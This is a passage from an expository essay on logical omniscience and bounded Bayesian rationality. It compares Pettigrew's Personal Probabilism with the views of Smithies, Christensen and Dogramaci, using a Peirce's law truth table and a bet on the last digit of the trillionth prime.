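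Defenders of the usual standard therefore need a reason to leave out the last row even for an agent that has not noticed the implication. In *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*, Dethier argues that a concern for truth alone cannot provide one. If we leave out a case because it could never have been true, we must also leave out the case in which water is not H<sub>2</sub>O. Nobody could then have rationally doubted that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, even before modern chemistry. To treat logic differently from chemistry, we have to appeal to evidence as well as truth. Dethier does not reject the usual standard, but this argument helps Pettigrew, because once evidence matters, it is natural to ask what evidence this particular agent has.

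Schwarz has a different objection, which applies to any theory that uses impossible cases. He explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. For a two-digit number, 10a + b = 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. She already knew every fact he used and would not have expected any step to fail, so it is hard to say what situation she had previously thought possible.

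Pettigrew can reply that a case only has to make each of the agent's sentences true or false, and doesn't have to be imaginable in detail. That is enough for his theorems. But such a model only records that the girl became more confident, without explaining what the conversation changed.

### A tautology, row by row

Pettigrew's own example is a first-year student who has just learned about truth tables and is looking at Peirce's law:

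if [if (if p then q) then p] then p

The law is a tautology, so a coherent student would be certain of it before checking any rows. Suppose instead that the student considers the four rows equally likely to describe the world, and gives each unchecked row an even chance of making the law true. The law then starts with a probability of 0.5, and the claim that it is a tautology starts with (1/2)<sup>4</sup> = 1/16. Checking the rows from top to bottom raises both probabilities.

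| p | q | if p then q | if (if p then q) then p | Peirce's law | Probability that the law is true | Probability that it is a tautology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T | 0.625 | 1/8 |
| T | F | F | T | T | 0.75 | 1/4 |
| F | T | T | F | T | 0.875 | 1/2 |
| F | F | T | F | T | 1 | 1 |

After two rows, for example, the law is certainly true in half of the cases and has an even chance of being true in the other half, so its probability is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A student who expected textbook exercises to be tautologies would start with a higher probability, and Pettigrew's standard allows that too.

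His rule for learning is to spread the agent's probability over the cases it has not ruled out, delete the ones it now rules out, and rescale the rest. Gaifman's conditions include no such rule. However, the agent's existing probabilities may not determine how much each case gets. For example, the agent that gave 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to C before noticing that C is "A or B" could end up with any probability for A from 0 to 0.5, depending on how it spreads its probability over the eight combinations of true and false for A, B and C.

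An agent can rule out a case by observation or a logic tutor's testimony as well as by proof. Pettigrew's agent can therefore use evidence that Manfred's last step excludes.

### When is it irrational not to think?

A standard that depends on what the agent has ruled out may seem to excuse people who refuse to think. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, raises a related worry about philosopher Robbie Williams's theory, which requires certainty only about what must be true as the agent sees it. A student might understand a correct proof and be certain of its premises, but still doubt the conclusion. The student can always say that, for them, the conclusion might be false, so it seems that nobody could ever break the rule.

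Pettigrew replies that ruling out a case and setting a probability are separate processes. He has taught logic for years and has often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not-q then not-p". If some lapse left him only 50% sure of it, he would be breaking the rule, so the rule has content. But to apply the rule, we need to know when someone has ruled out a case, and Pettigrew deliberately leaves that open.

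For people who never do the reasoning, he follows Hacking in using a theorem that Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, an agent that can get free information before a decision should expect to do at least as well by waiting for it as by deciding now. If the information has a cost, the agent should get it whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost.

Suppose there is a £10 prize for naming the last digit of the trillionth prime. Someone who gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 expects to win £1 on average. If they expect that a moment's thought would rule out six digits, their average winnings would rise to £2.50, so the thought is worth £1.50 to them. Skipping that thought would normally be irrational. Finding the exact digit would be worth another £7.50, but working it out by hand would take far more effort than that sum justifies. The same reasoning explains why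 we blame a logic teacher for missing something we would forgive a student for missing, since the teacher could have worked it out with much less effort.

This goes some way towards answering Savage, though the theorem does not settle how much thought to spend on estimating the gain.

Logical reasoning uses no scarce resources for an agent with unlimited time and memory, so Pettigrew concludes that such an agent should be logically omniscient. It need not know everything about the physical world, because experiments would still use scarce resources.

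### Logical truths as reasons

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to costs. Our reasons for beliefs about the weather come from experience, but Smithies holds that the reason to believe a logical truth is the truth itself, whether or not anybody has proved it. If the axioms of arithmetic hold, the trillionth prime ends in 3. That conditional is a logical truth, so on this view the bettor already has a conclusive reason to be certain of it, and falls short of ideal rationality by doubting it.

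Smithies supports this asymmetry between logic and experience with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Kelly knows that anyone near a grizzly bear cub is in danger, and that she is near one, but she doesn't connect the two facts. Cherry also knows that bear cubs mean danger, but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, yet only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen thinks that an agent who made no mistakes like Kelly's would be logically omniscient.

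Ordinary people need a different standard from ideal reasoners. Christensen points out that even after checking a complicated proof several times, you should not bet your house against a nickel that it is correct. Smithies agrees, because people make mistakes. An ideal reasoner should take the bet.

Smithies measures how close a person comes to the ideal by the quality of their reasoning, rather than by how close their probabilities are to the ideal ones. His example is a list of 50 theorems and 50 sentences that logic refutes, all so complicated that a person can do no better than chance at telling them apart. That person should give each sentence a probability of 0.5. Someone who guessed and happened to be certain of exactly the right 50 would match the ideal probabilities, but only by luck.

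This conflicts with using rates of incoherence to judge a reasoner. The lucky guesser would have a rate of zero, while the person who sensibly gave 0.5 to everything would have a face-value rate of 0.5. Smithies seems right about who has reasoned better. The rates are still useful for judging a set of prices, regardless of who set them or why.

*Ideal rationality and the relation between propositional and doxastic justification* describes a drawback of defining reasons by what an ideal reasoner would believe. If a belief can be justified only when there is such a reason for it, some plausible attitudes are unjustified. Assigning 0.5 to each of the hundred sentences seems to be an example, since an ideal reasoner would assign each one 0 or 1.

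### Doubting a proof you have found

Another of Christensen's examples concerns sentences the agent has already proved. You have coffee with a friend, then prove a theorem and check the proof several times. Your palms are sweaty, which you attribute to excitement. A trusted colleague then tells you that the friend has been slipping people a drug that makes 99% of them reason badly. They notice no change except, usually, sweaty palms.

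A coherent agent would stay certain of the theorem, and so certain that bad reasoning had not led it to a false belief about it. For a person, this would be absurdly dogmatic. Smithies agrees, but thinks the warning leaves your reason for believing the theorem intact and only prevents you from using it properly. By ordinary standards, you should become less confident.

Whichever explanation is right, a bounded agent should respond to the warning. Manfred's robot gives every sentence in its theorem pool a probability of 1, and a report that its prover was faulty would not change this. So an agent should not base its probabilities on the pool alone, even for sentences it has proved.

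### Does a perfectly rational person know every theorem?

Dogramaci denies that even ideal rationality requires omniscience. An "ideal" reasoner could mean one without human limits or one who never breaks a rule of rationality. Smithies needs the second meaning, but Dogramaci sees no reason why someone who never broke a rule would have unlimited speed or memory. We could imagine someone who counts jellybeans ideally fast, but nobody is irrational for failing to count every jar.

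Dogramaci argues that Kelly makes a mistake because she ought to care whether she is in danger. He follows the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who advised against cluttering the mind with pointless consequences such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". On this view, you must accept a consequence of what you know only if you are, or should be, interested in it and either it is simple or you recognise that it follows.

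For ordinary reasoners, Dogramaci strengthens Hacking's axioms by replacing what the agent knows with what it is in a position to know. Otherwise, people could avoid the axioms by refusing to form beliefs. He also turns the axioms into rules for revising probabilities. For example, a detective who can know that either the butler or the maid is guilty, but not both, must adjust the two probabilities until they add up to 1. The ten-second bettor must do the same with 1, 3, 7 and 9. But the bettor can't know in ten seconds that the answer is 3, so the rules do not require certainty that it is.

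The bettor's interest makes little difference here, because caring about the digit gives the bettor a reason to care about every step of the count. The limit has to come from what the bettor is in a position to know, a notion Dogramaci does not define. He also argues that a believer, unlike a chess player, never has to make a move and can form no opinion. That is a good reply about theorems nobody cares about, but the player with ten seconds has to name a digit.

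A standard based on computability might be more precise. Jennifer Carr defended ideal epistemology in 2022, and David Thorstad answered with a defence of bounded rationality. Lopez-Wild (2024), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, proposes a position between them, on which a computer must be able to calculate rational probabilities. Under this standard, an agent would not have to be certain of every theorem of arithmetic, since no computer can calculate coherent probabilities for arithmetic. But the standard would still be too demanding for an agent with ten seconds, who would have to recognise a tautology with 300 atoms because a computer could check the truth table if it had enough time.

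### Four ways to bet on one prime

The standards differ most clearly on people who guess. In the table, squared error is summed over all ten digits, and the last column assumes that each bettor could easily have ruled out six of them.

| Probabilities for the last digit | Squared error | Personal Probabilism | Smithies's ordinary standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 each for 1, 3, 7 and 9 | 0.75 | Allowed | Reasonable |
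| 1/10 for every digit | 0.90 | Allowed until the bettor rules some out | Unreasonable |
| Certain of 3, by a guess | 0 | Allowed | Unreasonable |
| Certain of 7, by a guess | 2.00 | Allowed | Unreasonable |

Personal Probabilism allows certainty about 7 because the bettor has not ruled it out. Someone who stakes everything on 7 wins if the answer is 7, so no bookmaker with the same information can be sure of beating them. Pettigrew's standard therefore explains why the bettor need not be certain of 3, but gives no reason to prefer 1/4 to a wild guess. That reason must come from elsewhere, such as a rule for treating the four digits alike or experience with the endings of other primes.
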